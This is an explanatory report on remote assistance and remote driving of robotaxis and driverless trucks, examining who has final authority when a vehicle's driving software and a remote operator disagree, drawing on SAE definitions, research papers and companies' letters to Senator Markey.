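# Remote Operation of Driverless Vehicles: Who Decides When the Vehicle and the Remote Operator Disagree

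## What remote operators do and where they can disagree with the vehicle

In a driverless vehicle, which may carry passengers or goods, onboard sensors and software do the driving. The companies that run these vehicles also employ people in control centres to help over a wireless link when the software meets a situation it cannot resolve. Companies call these people agents, tacticians or specialists, but the general term is remote operator. One operator serves many vehicles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, said in February 2026 that it had about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any time for roughly 3,000 vehicles (KrASIA, *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*). With about 43 cars each, operators cannot watch every car all the time and will often first see a scene when a car sends a request for help.

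Suppose a driverless car stops behind a double-parked van, and the only way past is across a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. The car sends a request to the control centre, and an operator opens its camera feeds. She sees a delivery van with its hazard lights on and an empty road beyond, so she tells the car to go round. Meanwhile, the car's software has detected something low and half hidden moving in the oncoming lane, and has computed that the car should wait. The object may be a cyclist whom the van hides from the operator's camera, or it may be a plastic bag. The van and the yellow line come from an example given by Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the industry's main standard on driving automation, in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). This report adds the moving object to create a conflict.

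"Disagreement" here means that the vehicle's software computes one action and the operator calls for another. Final authority is the power to decide what the vehicle does in that case.

### The driving system and its limits

The automated driving system (ADS) is the onboard hardware and software that drives the vehicle without a human driver. It performs the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road. The task includes choosing manoeuvres, such as overtaking, but not choosing the destination. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard engineers know as J3016, also includes crash avoidance in the task. Emergency braking against an operator's wishes is therefore an action of the ADS, not of a separate system.

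Every ADS has an operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it to work in, such as places, types of road, speeds and weather. Temporary changes within that domain cause much of the trouble. Hans and Walter (2025) give the examples of roadworks and accident scenes, where drivers have to ignore painted lines and signs that may still be in place (*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*).

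When the ADS cannot or should not go on, it brings the vehicle into a minimal risk condition, a stable and stationary state. At Level 4 of the J3016 scale, the level of today's robotaxis, the system must do this without human help. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens next. The stopped vehicle sends a request, and the operator examines the scene. If the reason for the stop has gone, she clears the vehicle to continue on the path it has calculated. If something still blocks that path, she enters an alternative manoeuvre. If neither works, she switches the ADS off, and a field worker goes to the vehicle. Wolf and colleagues based this sequence on the literature and meetings with experts, and had not yet tried it on the road. They also assume that the vehicle always stops safely.

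Help of this kind tends to begin from a standstill. Hans and Walter observe that an operator who only advises needs a static scene, so the vehicle has to stop first, which can hold up traffic, whereas a remote driver can take over on the move. (Hans works for Vay, a company that develops remote driving.)

### Assistance, driving and intervention

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) quotes the two J3016 definitions that several later schemes start from. Remote assistance is event-driven. A person at a distance gives a driverless vehicle "information or advice" so that it can continue its trip when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. In remote driving, a remote driver performs part or all of the dynamic driving task or its fallback in real time, which includes braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear. In Wendling's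 example, both get the car past the van. An operator with a joystick linked to the steering and brakes is driving remotely, while an operator who sends instructions that the car carries out itself is assisting. On her reading, the car is Level 3 in the first case and Level 4 in the second, although an onlooker would see the same manoeuvre.

Some commands fit neither definition well. Wolf and colleagues use the term remote intervention for an operator's direct influence on the vehicle's movement, status or visibility to others, without cooperation from the ADS and without driving. Examples include releasing the vehicle to start or continue its trip, switching it off, sounding its horn and bringing it to a safe halt. An operator who stops the vehicle this way overrides the ADS without steering.

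French and EU texts use "remote intervention" more broadly. *Automated road transport systems* (2024), from the French Ministry for Transportation, explains a French decree under which the term also covers instructing the vehicle to perform or change a manoeuvre, approving manoeuvres that the system proposes, and changing the route. Much of this would count as remote assistance under J3016. The EU regulation that the Ministry cites forbids the "remote intervention operator" to drive the vehicle. Even researchers who work together define the categories differently. Shi and colleagues, whose team includes two members of the Wolf paper's team, count switching off a defective vehicle as assistance.

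Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, considers the choice between "assistant" and "driver" too simple. His paper *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* distinguishes six roles, including supervisor, decision-maker and responder. The list covers the operator in the van scene, who touches no pedal but whose yes or no may send the car into the oncoming lane.

### Where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software

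Shi and colleagues propose a test based on the vehicle's own processing rather than on job titles. They divide the driving software into three stages. The *sense* stage takes in camera and lidar data, locates the vehicle, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will go. The *plan* stage chooses a behaviour, such as waiting or overtaking, then generates a collision-free path for it, and finally sets the speed along that path. In the *act* stage, a controller carries out the plan by operating the steering, throttle and brakes.

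Remote assistance and remote driving differ in the stage at which the vehicle processes the operator's input. In remote assistance, the input goes no further than the sense or plan stage, and the automated driving system still performs the driving task. In remote driving, the input goes directly to the controller or the actuators. In the van scene, the message "this van is parked" enters at the sense stage. The instruction "overtake" and a line that the operator draws around the van both enter at the plan stage. A steering angle that the controller carries out enters at the act stage.

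The equipment an operator uses therefore doesn't determine whether she is driving the vehicle or assisting it. Shi and colleagues describe a vehicle that detects an object it cannot interpret, perhaps a shadow or a road marking that the software has taken for an obstacle. If the operator, who has a steering wheel and pedals, steers as though to go round the object, the software can read this as "obstacle"; if she holds her course, it can read "clear". The car's wheels need not follow her steering. This is assistance, because she is using the steering wheel to tell the software whether the object is an obstacle. Mouse clicks, by contrast, would amount to remote driving if the software turned them directly into steering commands.

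This test shows who is driving, but not who prevails when the operator and the ADS disagree. In remote assistance, according to Shi and colleagues, the ADS can still verify or override the operator's input, or replan. A remote driver may face similar limits. Hans and Walter describe "shared control", in which an emergency braking system, for instance, overrides a remote driver whose commands fail a safety goal such as avoiding a collision. According to the French Ministry, an operator's intervention may prevail over the system's action even though the ADS still carries out the whole driving task.

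### Four kinds of disagreement

Some disputes are about facts. For example, a car comes up behind a stopped school bus, and what it should do depends on whether the bus's signals are flashing. The software classifies them as flashing, with low confidence, but the operator, looking at video against a low sun, answers that they are off. Her answer enters at the sense stage, where it can change the software's picture of the road. Shi and colleagues warn that an operator who marks an area as drivable may cause the ADS to ignore an object it had already detected there. Because the vehicle is then outside its design domain and can no longer avoid collisions reliably, they require the operator to keep watching. A vehicle may hold a veto, which lets it prevent an action but not order one. The veto depends on the software's picture of the road, however, and a wrong answer alters that picture before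 the software has checked anything against it.

In a dispute about permission, the operator and the software may identify every object in the same way but disagree about whether the car may do something it normally may not, such as crossing a solid line. Wolf and colleagues treat such a crossing as a temporary extension of the design domain. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* retells another example from a best-practice document of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary lines lead traffic onto the shoulder, where the vehicle is not normally allowed to drive. The ADS can propose to follow the lines and wait for a release, which is an operator's approval of a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed but may not begin alone. If the operator withholds the release,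 the car stays where it is. The reverse can also happen, when the operator accepts the temporary lines but the software still applies its ordinary rule against driving on the shoulder.

When the operator and the vehicle disagree about a path, a compromise is possible. Motional, a robotaxi developer, shows an operator drawing a route around a vehicle that is stuck in an intersection. The company says the operator never takes control and the car remains fully autonomous. If her line runs too close to a kerb, or the car's software computes a different one, the software can still pass the obstacle on the side she chose and shift the line by half a metre. The software at the operator's desk may already have changed her input. Shi and colleagues give the example of a program that joins the operator's waypoints into a path before sending it.

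The remaining kind of disagreement is about whether the vehicle should move or stop right now. For example, an operator sees a car rolling towards a fallen cable and wants it to stop, while the ADS classifies the road as clear. Latency, the time a message takes to travel between vehicle and operator, matters most in this case because it delays both the images she sees and the command she sends. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from its definition of remote assistance, so such a stop command needs some other legal and technical basis. In Wolf and colleagues' scheme, either the operator or the ADS may trigger a stop. The vehicle resumes its own path only if the ADS is able to continue and the operator approves. If the ADS cannot continue, the operator can enter an alternative manoeuvre, which may mean driving the vehicle remotely. She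 can therefore keep a stopped vehicle where it is, but the ADS cannot veto her decision to move once she is driving.

One scene can involve several of these disputes. When the car is behind the van, the remote operator and the car's software may disagree about whether the object is a cyclist and, once that is settled, about whether the yellow line still forbids the manoeuvre.

### Who is right, and who prevails

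If the operator and the vehicle disagree about whether to go or wait, one of them must be wrong, but if they disagree about which path to take, both can be right or both wrong. The table compares these cases under three simple rules for who has final authority. Actual designs mix these rules. US robotaxi companies mostly describe the vehicle as having final authority, while other developers let the operator correct or replace its decision.

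| Case | Example | The vehicle decides | The operator decides | The vehicle moves only if both approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator right, vehicle wrong | The software takes a shadow for an obstacle | The car stays and blocks the lane | The car drives on | The car stays and blocks the lane |
| Operator wrong, vehicle right | The operator overlooks a cyclist behind the van | The car waits | The car pulls out in front of the cyclist | The car waits |
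| Both right | Each has a safe path, and the paths differ | The car takes its own path | The car takes the operator's path | The car waits until they settle on one |
| Both wrong | Each has a path into a street that a road crew has closed | The car enters the closure | The car enters the closure | The car stays out only while they disagree |

Every column includes bad outcomes. A vehicle with final authority can get stuck in front of a shadow, and an operator with final authority can send it into a cyclist. Requiring both to approve prevents some crashes but causes more standstills, and it fails when both approve the same mistake. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* discusses such a case. A Waymo car entered a junction on a remote operator's mistaken command, and a moped rider who had a green light fell, presumably in reaction to the car. No injuries were reported. The vehicle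 followed the command, so there was no disagreement for a rule to settle.

Vehicles also make mistakes that no operator caused. According to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026), California banned Waymo's freeway service in November 2026 after one of its cars tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic and others entered a construction closure. An operator with a stop command could in principle have helped if she had been watching and her command had arrived in time.

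The less harmful rule depends on how often each side errs and how much harm its errors do. Suppose a stationary car refuses an instruction to move. Let *p* be the share of such disputes in which the operator is right, *D* the harm from a needless wait, and *H* the harm from moving when the car should have stayed. The average harm per dispute is *p* × *D* if the vehicle decides and (1 − *p*) × *H* if the operator decides. If *H* is a thousand times *D*, letting the operator decide does less harm only if the operator is right in more than 1,000 of every 1,001 disputes. This is a strong argument for letting a stationary vehicle refuse.

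When the car is moving and the operator wants it to stop, the same reasoning favours obeying her, because a needless stop is the less harmful error. Both results assume that standing still does little harm, which is untrue on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance. In such places *D* can come close to *H*, and the case for refusal weakens.

### Responsibility and who starts the exchange

Final authority is also separate from legal responsibility. According to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, Texas law treats an engaged ADS as the vehicle's operator, but traffic citations generally go to the owner or the company that holds the commercial authorisation, so the party held responsible for a manoeuvre may have had no part in the decision. Robotaxi companies have usually held that remote assistants only give advice and that the onboard computer remains responsible for safety, a position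 Koopman disputes.

Who initiates contact also does not determine who has final authority. Shi and colleagues call assistance reactive when the ADS requests it and proactive when an operator notices a need while monitoring; Wolf and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, prefer reactive assistance. A vehicle may request assistance and then reject the operator's answer. An operator may also intervene without a request, either with a stop command that the vehicle must execute or with a suggestion that it can reject.

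## Designs in which the vehicle has the last word

On 3 February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven developers of driverless vehicles to ask how they use remote operators. Six replied that the ADS stays in control and can refuse what an operator sends. These were Waymo, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro, which work on passenger vehicles, and Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares Aurora's operators to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The seventh, Tesla, also lets its operators drive a car at low speed as a last resort.

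The replies are the companies' descriptions of their own products. Markey's staff relied on them and on follow-up questions.

### One exchange, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the company's letter to Markey together give the fullest account of an exchange between a vehicle and a remote operator. Suppose a Waymo car approaches a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The software cannot determine which lane they close, so it sends that question to the control centre. It may also send a question when it could confidently proceed without help, which Waymo describes as a safety redundancy. Waymo's system then assigns the request to an available operator certified for that type of question.

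The operator opens live feeds from the car's exterior cameras, next to a 3D picture of what the software has detected. She can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. For the cones, she only has to say which lane is closed. In harder cases she can ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex ones, propose a path.

While she looks, the car waits or keeps driving, and its software continues to work on the problem. Waymo told Markey that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an answer arrives. For instance, a lorry may have moved, or the car may have rolled far enough forward to see the cones better.

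If the answer arrives in time, the software compares it with what the sensors detect at that moment, which may differ from what the operator saw. The car then follows, delays, adjusts or rejects the suggestion. Waymo's letter cites a video that shows a delay. An operator has suggested a route, but the software has detected a cyclist who will soon be in the way, so the car waits. Once the road is clear, the car reverses to make room, the operator suggests that it merge back into the road, and it does.

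In that case, the operator and the software agreed on the manoeuvre and differed only on when to begin it. The car's sensors also had a clear view of the cyclist. The clip therefore illustrates well how a car can catch a path that has become unsafe, but it is a single case that Waymo selected.

Sometimes the exchange with the operator fails, and the car stops because its software calculates that stopping is safest. The car may later set off again by itself, or Waymo may have to send a roadside crew to retrieve it. The operator returns to a general pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

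### How the six companies describe their designs

The table compares the six letters. "RVA" is Motional's abbreviation for its remote assistance.

| Company | Who starts the exchange | What the operator may send | The company's words on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The ADS | Answers, lane closures, a lane to use, a suggested path | "designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe" |
| Zoox | The ADS, although operators monitor the fleet | An assessment of the scene, a suggested path | "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality" |
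| Aurora | The truck | Information or advice | "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely" |
| Motional | The ADS; unclear for directions to move or stop | Approval of a proposed plan, another path, a direction to move or stop | "it will not proceed, regardless of an RVA suggestion" |
| May Mobility | Unclear | Approval of a choice the vehicle proposes, a suggestion | "can reject, adjust or delay implementation of the route suggestion" |
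| Nuro | Not stated; operators help when the vehicle meets uncertainty | "Limited, structured input" | "designed to override remote assistant inputs that could create a risk to safety" |

Waymo has the strictest rule about who may start an exchange. Its operators do not watch cars for trouble, and they give advice only when the ADS requests it. Zoox's operators monitor the robotaxis but take no part in driving decisions until a request comes in. Motional describes the same sequence, but adds that in limited circumstances, such as an emergency scene, an operator may direct a vehicle to move or to stop safely. The company does not say whether the vehicle must first have requested help. May Mobility describes both vehicles that propose choices and operators who "initiate" sessions.

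The rule matters because when only the ADS can start an exchange, it also determines which of its mistakes a human sees. If the software misreads a scene with high confidence, it sends no request. A Waymo operator would then have no chance to correct the mistake, even if she could have seen the scene clearly. Being able to refuse bad advice protects the car, but it doesn't help when the car fails to request advice it needs.

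After a collision, Waymo's software alerts operators, who confirm that a crash has occurred, but Waymo designed the car to pull over with or without that confirmation. When a Waymo car struck a pupil in Santa Monica, California, a remote operator called emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb, according to preliminary federal findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

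The promises about refusal also differ in scope. Motional's letter gives the example of an object in the planned path. The Waymo sentence in the table covers unsafe paths, but elsewhere in the letter the company claims more broadly that the ADS can reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate", without giving a criterion. Only Aurora adds the qualification that the truck acts on suggestions "to the full extent of its capability". Zoox makes the broadest claim, assuring Markey that a robotaxi would disregard guidance that conflicts with reality even if the operator's picture of the scene were out of date. But software can compare guidance only with its own picture of reality, and that picture may be incomplete, which is often why the robotaxi requested help.

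### Approvals, and a tool that moves a stopped car

At Motional and May Mobility, the operator's job is often to approve or reject a plan the vehicle has already made. In Motional's example, a car encounters unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, stops, and sends the control centre a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The operator may approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to reach an outer lane and get past the blockage. The ADS checks its surroundings again just before carrying out the plan and goes ahead only if it detects no danger.

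May Mobility's operators suggest or approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", and the ADS must then validate what the operator has sent. If the vehicle needs the approval before it can act, which is the natural reading of the letter, this is a release, because the vehicle moves only when both the operator and the ADS agree. The ADS makes the final decision to move, but the operator can keep the vehicle where it is by withholding approval.

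The operator and the ADS check different things. An ADS that has proposed a manoeuvre has presumably already found a path free of obstacles, so its second check mainly catches whatever has changed since. The operator judges whether the manoeuvre is permitted, for example whether the car may cross a solid line because roadworks have closed its lane. If she is wrong, the obstacle check will not detect the error.

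One of Waymo's tools is harder to describe as "advice". If a car has stopped partly in a traffic lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained operator in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles and for a short distance, until it is fully on the shoulder. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

Under Shi and colleagues' proposed test, the tool would count as remote driving if the operator's steering angle went straight to the car's controller, and as remote assistance if the ADS treated it as a request and planned the movement itself. Waymo's statement that the operator "could prompt the AV to move forward" fits either design, and the company does not explain whether the car can refuse. The tool exists because a car stuck in fast traffic is in danger until it moves, so refusing the prompt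 there could be worse than following it.

### Paths the vehicle can check and answers it cannot

The case for letting the vehicle refuse is strongest when the operator sends a path, which is a line on the road for the car to follow. The ADS sets the car's speed along the path, so it can calculate where the car would be at each moment. It can then check, without the operator's help, whether any object it has detected is predicted to be in the way. Its information is also more recent than the operator's, because latency delays both her video and her reply.

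A vehicle's ability to refuse remote instructions also gives some protection against hackers. Interiano points out that nobody, whether an employee or an intruder, can steer, brake or accelerate an Aurora truck remotely, and that the truck would reject an unsafe recommendation. Waymo makes a similar argument.

Answers to questions are harder to check. The software queries the operator about which lane the cones close because its own evidence is inconclusive. When she replies "the left one", the software can compare her reply only with that same evidence, unless something new comes into view.

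A calculation shows how much weight the answer then carries. Suppose a car has stopped behind a school bus and its software puts the probability that the bus's warning signals are active at *q*. Suppose also that operators answer such questions correctly with probability *r*, whether the signals are on or off. If the operator answers "no", the probability that the signals are nevertheless active is, by Bayes' rule,

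*q*(1 − *r*) / [*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*r*].

If *r* is 98 per cent and the software began 60 per cent certain, the operator's "no" lowers its certainty to 3 per cent, and a car that relies on that answer will drive on. If the software began 99.9 per cent certain, the same answer leaves it at about 95 per cent, which is good reason for the car to refuse. But software that certain seldom needs to ask. These figures are invented, and none of the six companies explained to Markey how its software weighs an answer. Whatever the exact numbers, the operator's answer has more influence when the software is less certain, and uncertainty is usually why it asks.

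This is slightly less of a problem for Waymo, whose cars send some requests even when they could proceed without an answer. In those cases, the software has its own assessment of the situation, which gives it a basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo car sent almost exactly this question about a stopped school bus, received a mistaken "No" and drove past, according to preliminary federal findings reported by Land Line. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The case justifies that doubt for answers to a car's questions, but it doesn't show that a car would also accept a path through a cyclist. When the path past a stopped school bus is clear, a check for obstacles won't prevent the car from passing illegally.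 The law requires drivers to stop because a child who is not yet in view may appear.

The line between paths and answers is slightly blurred. The vehicle can detect a wrong answer when new evidence appears, as when a road worker steps into a lane that the operator has called open. Some bad paths, however, pass every check because the sensors or the software do not recognise the hazard. Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A car that drives into water on its own route would probably also accept an operator's path through it.

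When the vehicle cannot check an operator's answer, safety depends on the operator getting it right, so the companies' quality control matters even if, as they say, the ADS is always in charge. Waymo tests each operator separately for every type of request, partly in simulations that replay recorded events. It then samples real sessions to measure correctness and handling time, withdraws an operator's certificate immediately after a mistake, and recertifies all operators every six months. When May Mobility finds a session that an operator could have handled better, it rebuilds the event as a training simulation and counsels the operator; repeated or severe errors can lead to dismissal. Motional measures whether sessions succeed and how long operators take to connect and to resolve them.

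Time pressure is a worry because quick answers may be less careful. None of the letters gives an error rate. Markey had also asked for every crash or near miss to which remote assistance contributed. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, though May Mobility pointed to the public federal crash database. Aurora repeated that its operators do not drive the trucks.

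One remedy would be to put critical questions to two operators and let the car move only if they agree. If each errs 2 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 0.04 per cent of cases. But their errors would often be related, because both would see the same video, with the same glare. None of the six companies describes such a procedure in its letter.

### What the industry's best practice and the audit covered

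Waymo and Aurora both appeal to AVSC (2023), a document by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, the industry group whose roadworks example appeared earlier. It uses "triggers" to mean conditions in which a vehicle meets something beyond its ADS's design capabilities and can request assistance. Like J3016, it limits assistance to guidance without direct control of the vehicle. According to a proposal to cite it in United Nations guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, AVSC (2023) divides remote functions into those that deal with vehicles and those that deal with people, with more specific types within each group. Interiano adds that it contains guidance on training operators and responding to triggers.

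According to Interiano, the best practice also provides that the ADS alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. The industry's definition of remote assistance thus leaves the final decision to the vehicle, and a system that let operators force a manoeuvre would not qualify. A regulator can therefore infer from conformity which kind of system a company runs, but not how reliably that system recognises a bad suggestion. Neither AVSC's own summary nor Aurora's description mentions a test or a pass mark for recognising bad suggestions.

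The companies also wrote the standard they cite. According to SAE Update (2024), AVSC publishes a best practice only when all its members agree, and Aurora, a member, says it "led the charge" for clear definitions. The unanimity rule gives rival companies common terms, but it also lets any member block requirements it would find hard to meet.

In 2025 Waymo had the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance. The auditors examined training and working practices and spent several days at an operations site, according to Waymo (2025). They confirmed that the company's policies and practices followed the AVSC document. In its letter to Markey, Waymo adds that the audit included cybersecurity and considered whether the operators' activities met the definition of assistance rather than remote driving. Waymo says it knows of no other company that had undergone such an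 audit.

An outside examination of this kind gives some independent support to Waymo's claims that its remote operators do not drive the cars and that it trains those operators as it says. But Waymo's two accounts do not mention any trial in which the auditors sent a car unsafe paths or wrong answers and recorded its response. TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's safety case, the structured argument, with evidence, that the cars are safe enough for public roads. For that audit it reviewed how the company builds and manages the argument and interviewed staff, but Waymo again reports no test of whether a car would refuse bad guidance.

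In August 2026 the consortium published guidance on the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants and on the human factors that affect their performance (AVSC, 2026). It came out after the letters and the audit, so it was not available as a standard for judging the companies in either. It may be the more useful of the two documents when a remote assistant gives an answer that the vehicle cannot check.

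### How often operators answer, and how often vehicles refuse

Markey's office reports that every company he questioned declined to disclose how often its vehicles consult an operator. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of the ADS, since most requests resolve themselves. It said that requests per mile have fallen "materially" over time. May Mobility objected that companies count sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead.

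Motional reports that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now, a drop it attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. Operators now deal with different problems, which may well be harder, but Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so these shares do not show that operators deal with fewer problems.

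Waymo's staffing figures limit how much human attention each trip can receive. In February 2026, its roughly 70 operators on duty supported more than 400,000 paid trips a week. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the 70 include the team that deals with collisions and emergency services. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 working hours a week, or at most about 106 seconds per trip. The average must be lower, because operators also wait for requests and check whether cars are clean. That is too little time to supervise whole trips, but enough to answer several short questions on every trip or a single long one on every tenth. The public figures are not detailed enough to tell which of these occurs.

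Waymo's fleet has since grown from roughly 3,000 cars. The company recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026, according to CBS News, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from a less established outlet, gives 4,488 as the number in two later recalls. The public figure for operators has not been updated to match. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* gives a fleet of over 3,800 but still cites the February figure of 70 operators. It also treats 70 as the whole workforce, when it is the number on duty at one time. If Waymo still had 70 operators on duty for 4,488 cars, each would cover about 64 cars instead of 43, but it may have hired more.

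Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination, not which of them is driving. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas. Operators were on call during those miles, so the figure, which is Waymo's own, is evidence about the combination. It cannot show how much of the result is due to the operators, or whether the cars' refusals prevented any crashes.

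A rate of rejected suggestions would help with that last question, but none of the six letters contains one. Markey's closest question was about the share of sessions in which human input changes the vehicle's driving plan, and the companies did not disclose that either. A rejection rate alone would also not show what share of all suggestions are unsafe and get through. Let *e* be the share of suggestions that are unsafe, *d* the share of those that the vehicle rejects, and *f* the share of safe suggestions that it wrongly rejects. The rejection rate is then *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*, while the share that are unsafe and get through is *e*(1 − *d*).

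Suppose two companies each report that their vehicles reject 2 per cent of suggestions. At the first, 2 per cent of suggestions are unsafe, and the vehicles reject exactly those. At the second, 4 per cent are unsafe, but the vehicles accept them all and reject only good suggestions. Both companies would publish the same rate, although the first fleet would carry out no unsafe suggestions and the second would carry out 4 unsafe suggestions in every 100 it received.

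To tell such fleets apart, a tester would have to send vehicles suggestions known to be wrong, in simulation or on a closed course, and count how many they catch. The tester would need to count paths and answers separately, since a fleet could catch almost every bad path but miss many wrong answers. Waymo says that before every software release it validates that its vehicles refuse unsafe paths, but it gave Markey no results and did not mention a comparable test for wrong answers.

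## Designs in which the operator can correct or overrule the vehicle

If a vehicle can reject any suggestion from the operator, it can reject a correct one and then stay where it is until its software reaches a different result or a field worker arrives. Some developers and researchers therefore let the operator make decisions in the vehicle's place, ranging from a single approval to the whole driving task.

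Schimpe's doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Uncoupled Shared Control Designs for Teleoperation of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (2023), sorts these designs by two levels of driving. At the tactical level, the operator or the software chooses a manoeuvre and a path. At the operational level, one or both set the speed along that path and control the steering and pedals. The table lists his designs along with stop commands, grouped by what happens to the vehicle's own safety check.

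| Design | What the operator sends | What the vehicle still controls | The vehicle's own safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | A yes or no, or a choice between paths on offer | Path, speed and steering | Remains |
| Waypoints | Points on a map or camera image | Speed and steering | Remains, if the vehicle validates the path |
| Trajectory | A path with a speed for each part of it | Keeping to the path | Disappears in the basic form |
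| Perception correction | A label for an object or an area | All the driving | Remains, but relies on the operator's label |
| Stop or deactivation | A single command | How it comes to a halt | No longer decides whether to go on |
| Shared control | Steering and pedal movements | Correction of dangerous commands | Remains for obstacles the software detects |
| Direct control | Steering and pedal movements | Nothing beyond fixed limits | Disappears |

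### Choosing a path and drawing one

In the simplest kind of release, the vehicle proposes one manoeuvre and waits for approval, as at Motional and May Mobility. In a more elaborate version, called collaborative planning, the vehicle computes several paths, shows them on the operator's screen and drives the one she picks. Schimpe describes a variant in which the software proposes manoeuvres that require it to relax a restriction of its operational design domain, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked van.

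When the operator chooses from a menu of paths that the vehicle can drive, selecting the wrong one by accident does little harm. The weakness is that she can't choose a path outside the menu. If the software has mistaken a shadow for a barrier, the menu won't include a path through the shadow.

Waypoints remove that limit. The operator clicks a series of points on a camera image or a map, and the vehicle plans its speed and steering to follow them. In some versions, the points mark out a corridor and the vehicle chooses its own path within it. In another, the operator drives a simulated car through a virtual environment and the real vehicle follows the recorded path. Zoox, Motional and Cruise have shown waypoint tools in videos.

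A waypoint tool can belong to either family of designs. The operator is advising if the vehicle checks her proposed path and may reject it, but she has final authority over the path if the vehicle must follow it, even though the software still controls the accelerator and brakes.

A trajectory fixes the speed as well as the path, so a vehicle under trajectory guidance only has to follow it. Schimpe counts this as remote driving. The method needs no working perception on board, so it could help a vehicle whose software can no longer interpret its surroundings. But such a vehicle also cannot check whether the road is still clear when it reaches the end of the trajectory. Some designs limit the danger by sending one short segment at a time. If the next segment doesn't arrive, the vehicle stops.

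### Correcting what the vehicle perceives

Johannes Feiler and Frank Diermeyer, researchers in Munich, proposed a design called perception modification. The vehicle sends the operator video, a list of the objects it has detected and a grid map of its surroundings. The operator compares the list and map with the video. She can then label an area as free space or an object as static, and the software plans again with the corrected data. The method suits false alarms and real objects that don't matter, such as a plastic bag.

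A wrong "free space" label is more dangerous than a wrong "static" label because it may cause the software to ignore an obstacle altogether. Suppose a car waits behind a van because its software expects the van to move off. If the operator labels the van "static", the software still treats it as an obstacle but plans a way round it. If the van then pulls out, the sensors can detect the movement. In a Zoox demonstration, an operator classified an object as static.

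Designers also have to decide how long a correction lasts. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) leaves this question open. Suppose a car has stopped for steam from a manhole and the operator marks the area as free. If the label persists, the software may also ignore a pedestrian who walks into the steam, but if it lapses at the first new detection, the car stops for the steam again.

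Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, suggest letting the operator override the vehicle when the constraint is logical, as with a shadow or a solid line, but not when there is a clear physical obstacle, such as a wall or a deep puddle.

The solid line is the easy case, since the car and the operator can both identify it correctly. The shadow is harder because a car that stops for one has classified it as an object, so the software can fail to distinguish this case from the wall. To apply the rule, a designer would need another signal. For instance, the car could keep its veto when the cameras and the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, both detect something solid, and accept the operator's label when only one of them does. That would still not resolve the puddle case. Waymo's cars drove into flooded streets, which suggests that software may fail to recognise deep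 water as an obstacle at all. Tener and Lanir leave these details to future work.

Perception modification also depends on the software having a separate perception stage. Some developers now train a single neural network to turn sensor data into driving commands. Such a network may have no list of objects for an operator to edit, and Brecht and colleagues acknowledge that these vehicles might need other methods.

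### Stopping the vehicle and driving it

A stop command contains very little information, but it replaces the vehicle's own decision about whether to continue. The vehicle's software still carries out the stop. An operator who deactivates the ADS goes further, because only a remote driver or a field worker can then move the vehicle.

Wolf and colleagues group the emergency stop with remote driving because both require someone to supervise the vehicle continuously. This makes the emergency stop less useful in a large fleet, where operators cannot watch every car. Wolf and colleagues consider giving the button to the fleet manager too, who oversees schedules and all the vehicles, but they doubt that someone monitoring a whole fleet knows enough about one car's surroundings.

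In direct control, the vehicle does whatever the remote driver commands. In Schimpe's shared-control designs, the automation can disconnect her inputs from the steering and brakes and correct them when they would lead to a collision. Otherwise, it follows her commands.

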